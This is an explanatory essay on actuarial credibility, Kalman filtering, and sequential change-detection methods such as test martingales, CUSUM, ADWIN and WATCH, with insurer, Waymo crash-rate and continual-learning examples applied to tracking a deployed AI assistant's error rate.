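When actuaries use a Kalman filter, the underlying risk is the object being tracked and the claims are the measurements. Mehra (1975), in *Credibility Theory and Kalman Filtering with Extensions*, derived the ordinary credibility formula by assuming that the risk doesn't change over time. He also pointed out that control engineers had methods for estimating unknown variances from data, which credibility theory needed. Zehnwirth and de Jong (1983), in *Credibility Theory and the Kalman Filter*, rewrote several well-known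 credibility models as Kalman filters. They stressed that the filter gives both a forecast and the likely size of its error at every step.

The filter's usual derivation assumes normally distributed noise, but counts of errors or claims are not normally distributed. Mehra answered that the filter still gives the best linear estimate without normality, as long as the noise is additive. In *Linear Filtering and Recursive Credibility Estimation*, Zehnwirth derived the same recursion for Poisson claims with a drifting risk.

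The general form is useful when exposure is irregular. If the company's reviewers stopped work for eight weeks after week four, the estimate would stay at 3.2%, but its typical error would grow from 0.53 points to 0.88. The first 100 conversations after the gap would get a weight of 0.30, about twice their weight without the gap. Bühlmann's basic formula does not account for the gap.

### How quickly insurers' records go stale

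Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, measured the decay in the records of 96 American insurers that sell commercial motor cover. He treated each insurer as a single policyholder, whose record is its annual losses divided by its premiums. He fitted his models to data from 2001 to 2005, using earlier years as history, and tested them on 2006 and 2007.

The standard formula uses one K for every policyholder. Morris divided the insurers into three equal groups by size and estimated K separately for each. K was about $0.6 million of premium for the small insurers, $9 million for the middle group and $51 million for the large ones, so the largest was about 90 times the smallest. The single K for all 96 insurers was $17.5 million, which gives a typical small insurer's record a weight of 0.16 instead of the 0.85 it would get from its own group's K.

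The standard method therefore predicted results for small insurers that were much too similar. Morris shows this with the calibration slope, found by regressing actual results on predicted ones, which should be 1. For the small insurers it was 4.0 (90% interval 2.5 to 4.9), so when the predictions for two of them differed by one percentage point, their actual results differed by about four.

Morris's own model estimates the prior, the credibility weight and the rate of decay together, and lets the last two vary with size. It brought the small insurers' slope to 1.0. The fitted credibility weights hardly varied with size at all, from 0.61 to 0.67. The decay rates varied a great deal. For each dollar of premium, a year's results count for this fraction of the following year's:

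| Size of insurer | Decay rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| Large | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.28 |

For a large insurer, the year before last counts for 13% as much as last year, and the year before that for about 2% as much. The intervals for the small and middle groups overlap so much that Morris doesn't regard the difference between them as real. The difference between these groups and the large insurers agrees with Jones and Gerber's formula, which gives the latest period more weight when drift is large relative to noise. A large insurer's results for a single year contain little noise, so their usefulness depends mostly on how recent they are. One big claim can dominate a small insurer's results for a year, so it's better to average over several years.

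The model's prediction error was 25% lower than the standard method's, with a 90% interval from 7% to 42%. A simpler method came within 2.5% of the model. Morris built it by modifying the standard formula one step at a time, adding a separate K for each size group, a prior that varies with size, and decay. The comparison between the two was unstable, with the simpler method 9.7% worse in 2006 and 2.7% better in 2007.

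Large insurers collect 91% of the premium in the sample, and Morris weights the errors by premium, so the overall figure mostly reflects their results. For this group, adding decay to the standard formula did about as well as the full model. The changes to the formula worked less well for small insurers. A separate K cut their error by 41%, but adding decay raised it again by 34%, apparently because their records had so much weight that any error in the decay rate carried over almost fully into the prediction.

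The 25% gain is not a reliable guide to how the model would perform elsewhere. When Morris applied the same model to another type of liability insurance, it did 1.3% worse than the standard formula, although the decay rates again fell with size. He also used losses as they stood ten years after each accident year, whereas an insurer setting next year's premium has to estimate how recent claims will turn out. And he left out 41 insurers with incomplete histories, many of them small, so the small insurers that remained may be unusually stable.

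An AI company with only a handful of deployments can't use this model, since Morris considers 96 insurers about the fewest from which its five to eight parameters can be estimated reliably. But a company can check whether the K it uses for its busiest deployments also suits its small ones, and where it reviews thousands of conversations a week, it can discount old conversations quickly.

### Waymo's cities and software versions

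The risk in Jang's paper is an AI system that goes through a series of software versions, so it is closer to the operator's problem. Jang counts 648 crashes, regardless of fault, involving Waymo's driverless taxis in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Jang interpolated the mileage from Waymo's running totals and divided it among the cities by each city's share of all miles driven up to the end of 2025. This method would overstate the crash rate in a city where service began recently, because that city would have a larger share of the latest miles than of the total.

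Jang first applies the standard credibility formula to each city, with the overall rate of 5.6 crashes per million miles as the prior:

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

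These weights imply a surprisingly large K of about 56 million miles. At the overall rate, Austin would have had about 41 crashes, and chance alone would very rarely produce the 74 it had. If Poisson variation were the only noise within a city, the same formula would put K at about 0.7 million miles, and even Austin's record would get a weight of 0.91. Jang instead measured the noise from the differences between software versions and calendar quarters within each city. By this calculation, the moderate weights come more from large variation within cities than from a shortage of crashes, although Jang reads them as a sign that the cities still have too little data.

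The fuller model multiplies a baseline crash rate by factors for the streets and weather, the city, the software version, and the combination of city and version. It draws the versions' factors independently from one distribution, so a new version is no more likely to resemble its immediate predecessor than any other version. In the random walk, by contrast, each period starts from where the last one ended. The public data would hardly support a more elaborate model, because they contain only three version labels, one of which accounts for about 99% of the crashes.

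Jang also lets cities inform one another's forecasts more if they are similar. The paper divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across and describes each by its roads, land use, population and crash history. A small neural network then learns to place hexagons close together if human drivers crash in them at similar rates. Averaged over whole cities, the similarity is 0.87 between Boston and San Francisco and 0.76 between Denver and Austin, where 1 means identical. A forecast for Boston is therefore based mostly on San Francisco.

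To test this, Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. The score is the log-likelihood, which is higher (less negative) when a model assigned more probability to what happened.

| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| City effects, no similarity | −28.2 |
| Similarity from human crash rates | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |
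| Similarity from raw features | −30.2 |

The losing model pools all the cities, although Jang describes the result as partial pooling beating no pooling. The test shows that a single rate for every city is a poor guide, and Phoenix alone accounts for more than three quarters of the gap. The other four models are practically tied, and their order changes from one run of the fitting algorithm to the next, so the test provides no evidence that similarity between cities helps.

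More crashes in the same four cities would not settle whether learned similarity helps, because the main source of noise is which cities are in the sample. Jang simulated data in which the learned similarity was correct by construction, and in about a quarter of the simulated four-city tests it still showed no advantage over ignoring similarity. With 40 crashes per city, the test would need about twelve cities for learned similarity to beat raw features 80% of the time. That figure assumes that the learned similarity is correct, and if it is only roughly correct, the test would probably need more cities. An operator who wants to know which earlier deployments of an AI model most resemble a new one faces the same difficulty, since extra conversations can't make up for a small number of deployments.

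### Forecasts below every observed city

Jang goes on to forecast crash rates for three cities before any local experience:

| City | Forecast (median) | 95% interval | Forecast × 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.7 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Denver | 1.0 | 0.2 to 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Boston | 1.2 | 0.1 to 8.3 | 7.2 |

Rates in the cities where the taxis already operate range from 2.9 to 10.2, and the medians are well below all of them. Even the top of Denver's interval is below the overall average, although Denver's forecast relies on Austin, which has the highest rate.

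The likely cause is that Jang's formula for a new city includes the baseline, the streets and weather, and the city, but not the software version. Leaving out the version amounts to assuming an average one, but the model's estimate for the dominant version is 1.81 on a logarithmic scale, which makes its crash rate about 6.1 times the baseline. The last column of the table multiplies the forecasts by that factor, and all three then fall within the observed range. This correction is rough, because a full one would also change the intervals.

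The factor of 6.1 is hard to interpret. The other two versions have estimated rates of about 0.4 times the baseline, so the dominant version appears to be about 15 times as dangerous as they are. But they account for only about 1% of the crashes, or six or seven. If they also drove about 1% of the miles, their crash rate would be roughly the same as the dominant version's. The difference is real only if they drove far more than that. Jang explains how the miles were divided among the cities but not among the versions, so the large version effect could be real or come from the way the miles were allocated. The same doubt applies to the low weights in the first table, which also depend on differences between versions.

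An insurer who relied on the uncorrected forecast would misread the first results. Jang treats one crash in a new city's first million miles as roughly normal and three as a bad result that would raise the Denver estimate from 1.0 to 1.8. But in the existing cities, three to ten crashes would be ordinary. An AI operator could similarly mistake a typical record for a deterioration if it averaged over all earlier versions of its model, including some that hardly anyone used.

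### Setting a price and withdrawing a system

Morris and Jang both estimate future risk so that an insurer can charge for it, but neither decides whether the risk should continue. Their models don't include the harm from leaving a dangerous system in service or the loss from withdrawing it, and they set no threshold for acting. Jang's estimates can't be used as prices yet, because the crash reports ignore fault. The estimates are about 5.4 crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.43 liability claims per million miles in an earlier study of Waymo. If the estimate for Denver doubled, an insurer could charge more, and the taxis would keep running unless somebody else stopped them.

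Morris mentions the Credibility Transformer of Richman and colleagues (2025), which builds a credibility-weighted average into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. An operator, however, needs to apply credibility to a model's record. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with its predecessor is closer to this, as it covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The variance of the changes in their rates from one release to the next, after subtracting sampling noise, would estimate δ per release instead of per week. An operator with such figures for several releases could set the drift from its own history instead of guessing it.

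## Testing for change instead of averaging

A credibility formula always gives an estimate, even when the record looks strange. It estimated the assistant's error rate at 2.7% assuming a fixed risk and 3.2% assuming a drifting one. But suppose the error rate was 2% up to conversation 300 and 10% after that. Both estimates would be wrong for both periods, and the company would think its assistant was slightly worse than usual while one customer in ten was getting a wrong answer.

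Before averaging, statisticians who test for change would check that the assistant is still the system the company assessed. If it isn't, including more of the older conversations makes the average worse. The company can choose the false alarm rate in advance, and some tests don't need a history of earlier deployments or a value of K.

If the error rate were still 2%, a batch of 100 conversations would contain ten or more errors about 3 times in 100,000. This figure overstates the evidence for a change, because the company chose the last batch for looking bad. But a record of 400 conversations contains only 301 runs of 100 consecutive conversations, so the chance that any of them has ten or more errors is at most 301 times as large, or about 1%.

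A bigger problem is that this calculation tests whether the error rate is 2%, not whether it has changed. An assistant with a constant error rate of 3% would produce such a batch about 25 times as often as one with a rate of 2%. To test for change alone, the company can take the 16 errors as given and calculate how often at least ten of them would fall in the last 100 conversations if the order were random. This would happen about 1.3 times in 1,000, which is still good evidence of a change, though much weaker than 3 in 100,000.

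### Evidence as winnings

These calculations are valid if the company does them once. Most operators check a dashboard repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard significance test at the 5% level after each new observation, which is a common way of monitoring AI models that grade other models' answers. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

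Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, avoid this by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In the assistant's case, the gambler could bet that the error rate is 10% and not 2%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

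0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth a test martingale if it starts at 1, never goes below zero and has this property of a fair game.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α by luck to at most α. Because the game is fair, a gambler who stops on reaching 100 still has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 100 can't be more than 1%. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how often the operator checks.

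The wealth in this example is also the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the record is at a 10% error rate than at 2%. It depends enormously on when the betting starts:

last 100 conversations: 5¹⁰ × (0.90/0.98)⁹⁰ ≈ 4,600

all 400 conversations: 5¹⁶ × (0.90/0.98)³⁸⁴ ≈ 0.001

A gambler who started betting at conversation 301 would have overwhelming evidence of a change. If the gambler had started at release, the first 300 conversations, with only six errors, would have reduced the stake to about 0.0000002. The ten later errors would then have multiplied it by 4,600, far too little to recover the losses.

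### Why monitors restart

At an error rate of 10%, a gambler with a fresh stake would need about 55 conversations on average to reach 100. A gambler who had bet through the first 300 conversations would need about 237. Every further 100 good conversations before the change would add about 61 conversations to the delay, so the longer an assistant had worked well, the longer the company would take to notice the change.

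Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the same thing can happen to monitors that make no assumptions about error rates. The delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the time before it, but if the monitor is restarted, the delay can grow with only the logarithm of that time. In one of their simulations, the restarted monitor was about 350 times faster at detecting the changes that came latest.

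The classic method with restarts is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954. It tracks the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. For the assistant, each error adds 1.61 to the total and each correct answer subtracts 0.085, and the operator resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. This gives the same result as choosing, with hindsight, the most favourable moment to have started betting. Nineteen correct answers cancel a single error, but errors that come close together add up.

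Suppose the six early errors were well spread out and the ten later ones came at conversations 310, 320 and so on. An alarm set by the company at a wealth of 1,000 (6.9 on the chart) would have gone off at conversation 380, the eighth of the later errors. The closely related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the winnings from every possible starting point instead of taking the largest.

Restarting weakens the guarantee, because a gambler who gets unlimited fresh stakes will eventually win enough by luck to set off a false alarm. The operator can only control the average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm when nothing has changed. With the alarm threshold at 1,000, this is at least 1,000 conversations, or ten weeks if reviewers read 100 a week. For CUSUM it is usually much longer.

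Run lengths can vary widely around their average. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with the alarm threshold set at one million. The average time to a false alarm was 1.1 million observations, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000. This variation makes retraining hard to plan, so they also propose a fixed schedule. The operator retrains on a planned date unless strong evidence of a change appears first, and the chance of a false alarm before that date is at most 3%.

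### Monitors that need no known error rates

The gambler chose to bet on 10% with the benefit of hindsight. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) objects that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts make strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, which operators seldom know. A gambler who keeps betting on 10% will almost certainly lose nearly everything eventually if the true error rate is below about 5%. If the assistant's errors had doubled to 4%, the gambler would therefore probably have lost money, and no alarm would have gone off. Splitting the stake between several rates reduces this risk and gives up little. With half on 4% and half on 10%, the gambler would still have won about 2,400 over the last 100 conversations.

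*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that uses the data to set how much of the past to keep. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations, splits it into an older and a newer part in many different ways, and compares the averages of the two parts each time. If two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to guess in advance how fast things will change.

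In the basic version, with n₀ older observations, n₁ newer ones and n in total, ADWIN drops the older part if the averages differ by more than

√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where δ sets the rate of false alarms. For the first 300 and last 100 conversations, with δ at 5%, this is 26 percentage points. The actual difference is 8 points, so ADWIN would keep all 400 conversations and report an average of 4%. A version that takes account of the low variance of rare errors needs a smaller difference, but still more than 8 points. ADWIN's guarantee holds for any error rates at all, and with only 16 errors the company pays for that generality by missing a change that CUSUM would have caught.

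Vovk and colleagues also do without known error rates, by betting on ranks. For each new case, their monitor calculates a score, such as the difference between the model's prediction and the truth, and ranks it among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that the ranks will be too high or too low, and the resulting wealth is called a conformal test martingale.

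They tested this on a model that predicted the quality ratings of white wines, by switching it to red wines without warning. The gambler's wealth reached about 10⁷⁰. With the alarm set to go off when wealth reached 100, the median delay was 70 red wines when the score distinguished predictions that were too high from those that were too low, and 222 when it didn't. In some runs the wealth stopped growing after about 900 red wines, because red wines were no longer unusual. An operator who ignores the first alarm therefore may not get stronger evidence later.

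The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, didn't use the ratings. It measured only how much a wine differed from those the model had learned from. It was very good at detecting red wine, but it couldn't show whether the predictions had got worse.

### Harmless and harmful changes

With enough data, a test for any change will detect changes too small or harmless to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore have the operator set a tolerance in advance. Their monitor computes a lower bound on the deployed model's error rate and raises an alarm only when that bound exceeds the tolerance plus an upper bound on the error rate before release. The bounds remain valid under continuous checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

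The gambler can include a tolerance too, by betting against a higher rate. For the last 100 conversations, the winnings from a bet on 10% depend on the claim that the gambler is betting against:

| Claim about the error rate | Winnings |
|---|---|
| No more than 2% | 4,600 |
| No more than 3% | 200 |
| No more than 4% | 29 |
| No more than 5% | 8 |

If the company had planned to start this test at conversation 301, with an alarm threshold of 20 (a 5% chance of a false alarm), it could have concluded that the rate had risen above 4%, but not that it had risen above 5%.

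When the error rate may vary over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average since deployment, so a long good record can still hide a recent rise in errors. After 3,000 conversations with 2% errors, a batch of 100 with 10% errors would raise the average only to 2.3%. They suggest starting a new test at every observation, which solves this problem but takes much more computing.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones by their cause. In one example, the patients seen by a sepsis model become younger. The model still predicts well because young adults are common in the training data and their risk is low and easy to predict. A conformal monitor raises an alarm anyway, because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the earlier ones.

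WATCH runs two monitors side by side, one that looks only at the inputs and a main one that looks at the prediction errors. When the input monitor detects a shift, the main monitor starts to reweight the earlier cases. If young patients have become twice as common, each earlier young patient counts double when the monitor ranks a new error. The ranks then remain equally likely if only the mix of patients has changed and the weights are right. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

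| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild shift in the inputs, which the weights have dealt with |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different for the weights to deal with |
| No alarm | Alarm | The right answers have changed |

If the company had changed its refund policy without updating the assistant, customers might keep asking the same questions, and WATCH would correctly diagnose a change in the right answers. But if the new policy also prompted new kinds of questions, both monitors could raise an alarm, and WATCH would diagnose only a change in the questions.

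In a test on American medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the truth at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard conformal monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In another test, the researchers brightened some of the photographs given to an image classifier. WATCH raised no alarm when the shift was mild or moderate, but it did when the shift was most severe, with only 30% of the photographs unaltered.

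They then changed the right answers and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods, with the tolerance set to zero. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

| Data | WATCH, no restarts | Error tracking, no restarts | WATCH, restarts | Error tracking, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
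| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH was three to five times as fast. With restarts, its advantage was much smaller and disappeared on the bicycle data. The standard conformal monitor was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the reweighting avoided needless alarms with almost no loss of speed. None of these experiments involved a language model, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and AI agents to future work.

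The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that its main theorem needs. The gambler's game is fair only if each rank is independent of the earlier ones, and this can fail even when every rank on its own is equally likely. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds a condition called bag sufficiency: once one knows which cases have occurred, their order must carry no further information about the next case. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The condition holds automatically for the shifts in inputs that WATCH was built to handle, so the omission does not affect their experiments. The condition does matter to anyone who extends the method to other kinds of change. For example, if one bad answer went viral and customers spent the next day trying to reproduce it, the order of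 the cases would carry information about the next one.

The guarantee also assumes the weights are correct. A main alarm can therefore occur because WATCH estimated the shift in inputs badly, even though the model works as well as before.

### Recalibrating or refitting a pricing model

Actuaries also test for change. Brauer and colleagues use a set of tests to decide how an insurer should repair a pricing model. They first test the ranking, checking whether policyholders with higher predicted risk still have more claims. They measure this with the Gini score, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Then they test calibration, checking whether the number of claims matches the predictions overall and at each price level.

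If everyone's risk has risen by the same proportion, the ranking is still right and only the overall level is wrong. The insurer can then recalibrate, which means keeping the model and adjusting all its predictions together. If the ranking is wrong, or the predictions are wrong at particular price levels, the insurer needs to refit the model.

Brauer and colleagues simulated claims for 67,801 French motor policies to check that the tests could tell these cases apart. In some simulations they raised claim rates for drivers over 30, with larger increases for older drivers, and in another they raised everyone's rate by 10%. The p-value is the chance of getting a ranking score at least as far from its usual value as the observed one if nothing had changed.

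| Simulated change | p-value of the ranking test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| 15% more claims at age 60 | 0.20 |
| 25% more claims at age 60 | 0.02 |
| 40% more claims at age 60 | 0.02 |
| 10% more claims at every age | 0.72 |

In the last case, the ranking test correctly detected no problem. The calibration tests detected a shift in the overall level (p < 0.001) but not at particular price levels (p = 0.29), which correctly indicated a need for recalibration.

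The risks in that simulation had changed, but a p-value of 0.20 would not normally count as evidence of change. Brauer and colleagues therefore argue that the usual 5% significance level misses too much drift. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, whereas a missed change leaves the insurer charging the wrong prices. They suggest a level of 32% or even higher, depending on the business. An insurer that tested a stable model every year at 32% would review it needlessly about once every three years. That may be acceptable when an alarm only prompts a review, but a company whose alarm automatically took its assistant out of service would want far fewer false alarms.

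Even when the ranking score has really dropped, refitting may not fully restore it. In the simulation with 25% more claims at age 60, the old model's score fell from 0.289 to 0.256. The new pattern of claims was harder to rank, so the true risks, which no refitted model could be expected to beat, scored only 0.272. Refitting could therefore have recovered about half of the loss.

The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. When Brauer and colleagues split some policies into shorter periods, as insurers' data systems often do, the model's predictions stayed the same but its score fell from 0.289 to 0.277. This drop of about one standard deviation is enough to reach the 32% level. They recommend combining each policy's records before testing.

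The company could use the same distinction if its assistant gave a confidence score with each answer and passed answers below a cut-off to a person. If errors had become more common at every level of confidence, the company could raise the cut-off to send more answers to a person. If the new errors came with high confidence, raising the cut-off would help very little, and the company would have to correct the assistant itself.

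### After an alarm

After an alarm, the company still has to estimate the new error rate. The rate in the last 100 conversations was 10%, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 5% to 18%. The 10% estimate is probably too high, because the company singled out this batch for its errors.

Restarting the credibility calculation at conversation 301 doesn't solve the problem, because with a K of 783 the 100 new conversations get a weight of only 0.11 and the estimate is 2.9%. That K reflects how much deployments normally differ, and a jump from 2% to 10% is far outside that range. An actuary would need a different prior for systems that have just set off an alarm.

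*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) describes a method that narrows down when a change happened. After an alarm from any monitor, the method tests each earlier observation as a possible changepoint and keeps those that the data don't rule out. With some assumptions about the form of the data, it also gives a range for the error rates before and after the change. Bayesian changepoint methods give each possible date a probability instead of keeping or rejecting it.

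Saha and Ramdas guarantee the range only for cases where the alarm is genuine, which the company can't check. They prove that if a monitor is bound to raise a false alarm eventually, as CUSUM is, no method that uses only dates before the alarm can promise to include the true changepoint 95% of the time. After a false alarm, the change either comes later or never comes, so a range of earlier dates can't include it.

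The company also needs to know whether the assistant or the reviewing changed, since a stricter reviewer may have taken over. To check this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and has the current grader, an AI model, regrade some of them at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect these old answers, so if their grades change, the grader must have changed. In 60 runs in which Li replaced the grading model with another version, the method identified the grader as the cause every time. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The company could do the same by mixing some old conversations in with the new ones it gives the reviewer.

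### Slow detection and missing baselines

All these methods take much longer to detect small changes than large ones. The figures in the table are rough averages. They assume that the error rate rises from 2%, that the gambler has a fresh stake and bets on the correct new rate, and that the alarm is set at 100.

| New error rate | Reviewed conversations before the alarm | Extra errors among them |
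|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,080 | 21 |
| 4% | 580 | 12 |
| 6% | 170 | 7 |
| 10% | 55 | 4 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly defends the monitor on the grounds that the expected delay shrinks as the change becomes more harmful. But the last column of the table shows that small changes do more total harm before the alarm. At 100 reviews a week, a rise to 3% would go unnoticed for about five months. The table also includes only the extra errors that reviewers see, and the assistant makes more in the conversations that nobody reads.

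A change that affects only some customers is even harder to detect. In Li's experiments, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, whereas separate monitors for each topic did. Each extra monitor adds false alarms, so the operator has to raise the threshold on every monitor.

A monitor can also miss a fault that was there from the start. If the assistant had had a 10% error rate since its first conversation, the record would be exchangeable and a conformal monitor would have nothing to detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in language models. Their performance declined from the first turn of a dialogue as the history built up, so the data that defined normal behaviour already included the decline. In one experiment with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the best detector caught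 only 6.7% of the changes the researchers had introduced. An actuary's prior would help here because it compares the assistant with other systems as well as with its own past.

Operators can shorten the delay by getting more information from each week's conversations. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which a second model grades a large number of cases while people check a small sample. The monitor compares the two sets of grades in the sample to estimate the second model's average error, then corrects the total for it. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, although a poor one won't speed up detection. With a second model as grader, the company could get some evidence from conversations that its reviewers never read.

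## Updating the model itself

With better monitoring, the company would learn sooner that its assistant had got worse, but customers would keep getting wrong answers until someone corrected it. Specialists in continual learning therefore see new evidence mainly as training material. An actuary reduces the 400 reviewed conversations to an estimated error rate of 2.7%, but an engineer can also use the 16 errors to teach the assistant what it should have said. If the ten later errors all concern a new refund policy, training the assistant on ten corrected answers will help customers more than a very precise estimate of the error rate.

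The main risk is that a neural network trained on something new can lose abilities it already had.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many tasks share the same weights, so training that improves answers about refunds may worsen answers about passwords. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

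The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data grow with every task. An operator may also have to delete old customer conversations. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, needs no old examples during the new training. It minimises

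loss = loss on new data + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the new value of weight i and θᵢ* is its old value. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sharply performance on the old task would suffer if that weight moved, and λ sets the importance of the old task as a whole. The penalty works like a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value, with the stiffest springs on the weights that mattered most.

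Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed way, then the same digits with a second shuffle, then with a third. Ordinary training ruined performance on the earlier versions. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first version but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned all three. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in a paper of the same title and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

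### Old weights as a prior

The penalty comes from Bayes' theorem. If the old and new data are independent, then

log p(θ | all data) = log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data) − constant

The posterior after the old data has become the prior for the new data. Bayesian online learning repeats this step with every batch, so it doesn't need the earlier data again. This is easy for the assistant's error rate. The company could update its Beta distribution after each conversation and get the same 2.7% as it would by updating on all 400 at once.

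Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on the old weights. They treated the weights as independent, which leaves one number per weight, Fᵢ, for how firmly the old data had fixed that weight. The negative logarithm of this Gaussian gives the quadratic penalty.

With a single parameter, the result is a credibility formula. Suppose the model consists only of p, a forecast of the assistant's error rate. A normal prior with mean 2% and variance a gives the penalty (p − 0.02)² / 2a. If the average of n conversations is roughly normal with variance v/n, the new data add a loss of n(p − 0.04)² / 2v. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

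n(p − 0.04)/v + (p − 0.02)/a = 0

p = Z × 4% + (1 − Z) × 2%, where Z = n / (n + v/a)

This is Bühlmann's estimate again, with the spring's stiffness, λF, equal to 1/a. A stiffer spring means a larger K and more weight on the old value.

The stiffness is set differently from Bühlmann's K, which reflects how much systems differ from one another and which a company can estimate from its earlier deployments. Fᵢ reflects how precisely the old data determined one weight in one system, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose λ by trying different values, at least in their work on video games. Each new task also adds its own penalty, so the springs get stiffer and later data count for less, which is appropriate if the world stays the same. The Kalman filter allows for change by adding uncertainty between measurements, but elastic weight consolidation has no such term.

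### Credibility against pretrained models

In insurance pricing, the model's output is an estimate of risk, so updating the model is the same as revising the belief, and the two approaches can be compared directly. *Adjusting Manual Rates to Own Experience* (Dutang, Spedicato and Guibert, 2025) compares them on agricultural insurance. It uses 11 years of claims from a pool of European insurers and five years from one member of the pool, and tests both approaches on the final year of that member's claims.

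Dutang and colleagues' hierarchical credibility model applies the weighted average at several levels, combining a small group's record with that of its class, the class's record with that of a broader class, and so on up to the whole portfolio. They compared it with a neural network and boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. They trained every model on the company's data alone, on the market's data alone, and on both. To use both, they trained the neural network and the trees on the market's data and then adapted them to the company, while they added a level to the credibility model that separates the company from the market.

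They used four measures. The Gini score measures how well a model ranks risks. The ratio of actual to predicted claims should be 1. The mean absolute error and the root mean squared error both measure the distance between predictions and outcomes, but the root mean squared error penalises large misses more heavily.

| Model | Training data | Gini | Actual / predicted | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
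|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Company | 0.909 | 0.78 | 269 | 4,977 |
| Neural network | Market | 0.921 | 0.92 | 208 | 3,195 |
| Neural network | Both | 0.925 | 0.97 | 202 | 3,368 |
| Boosted trees | Company | 0.924 | 0.84 | 249 | 4,912 |
| Boosted trees | Market | 0.939 | 0.97 | 187 | 3,066 |
| Boosted trees | Both | 0.940 | 1.05 | 179 | 3,199 |
| Hierarchical credibility | Company | 0.891 | 0.85 | 267 | 5,724 |
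| Hierarchical credibility | Market | 0.934 | 0.91 | 199 | 3,154 |
| Hierarchical credibility | Both | 0.897 | 0.99 | 246 | 5,126 |

The adapted trees performed best on ranking and mean absolute error. The trees trained only on market data performed best on root mean squared error, although the paper's text attributes that result to the adapted trees. A basic credibility model that was trained on market data and used only the risk's location came closest on total claims, with a ratio of 1.01.

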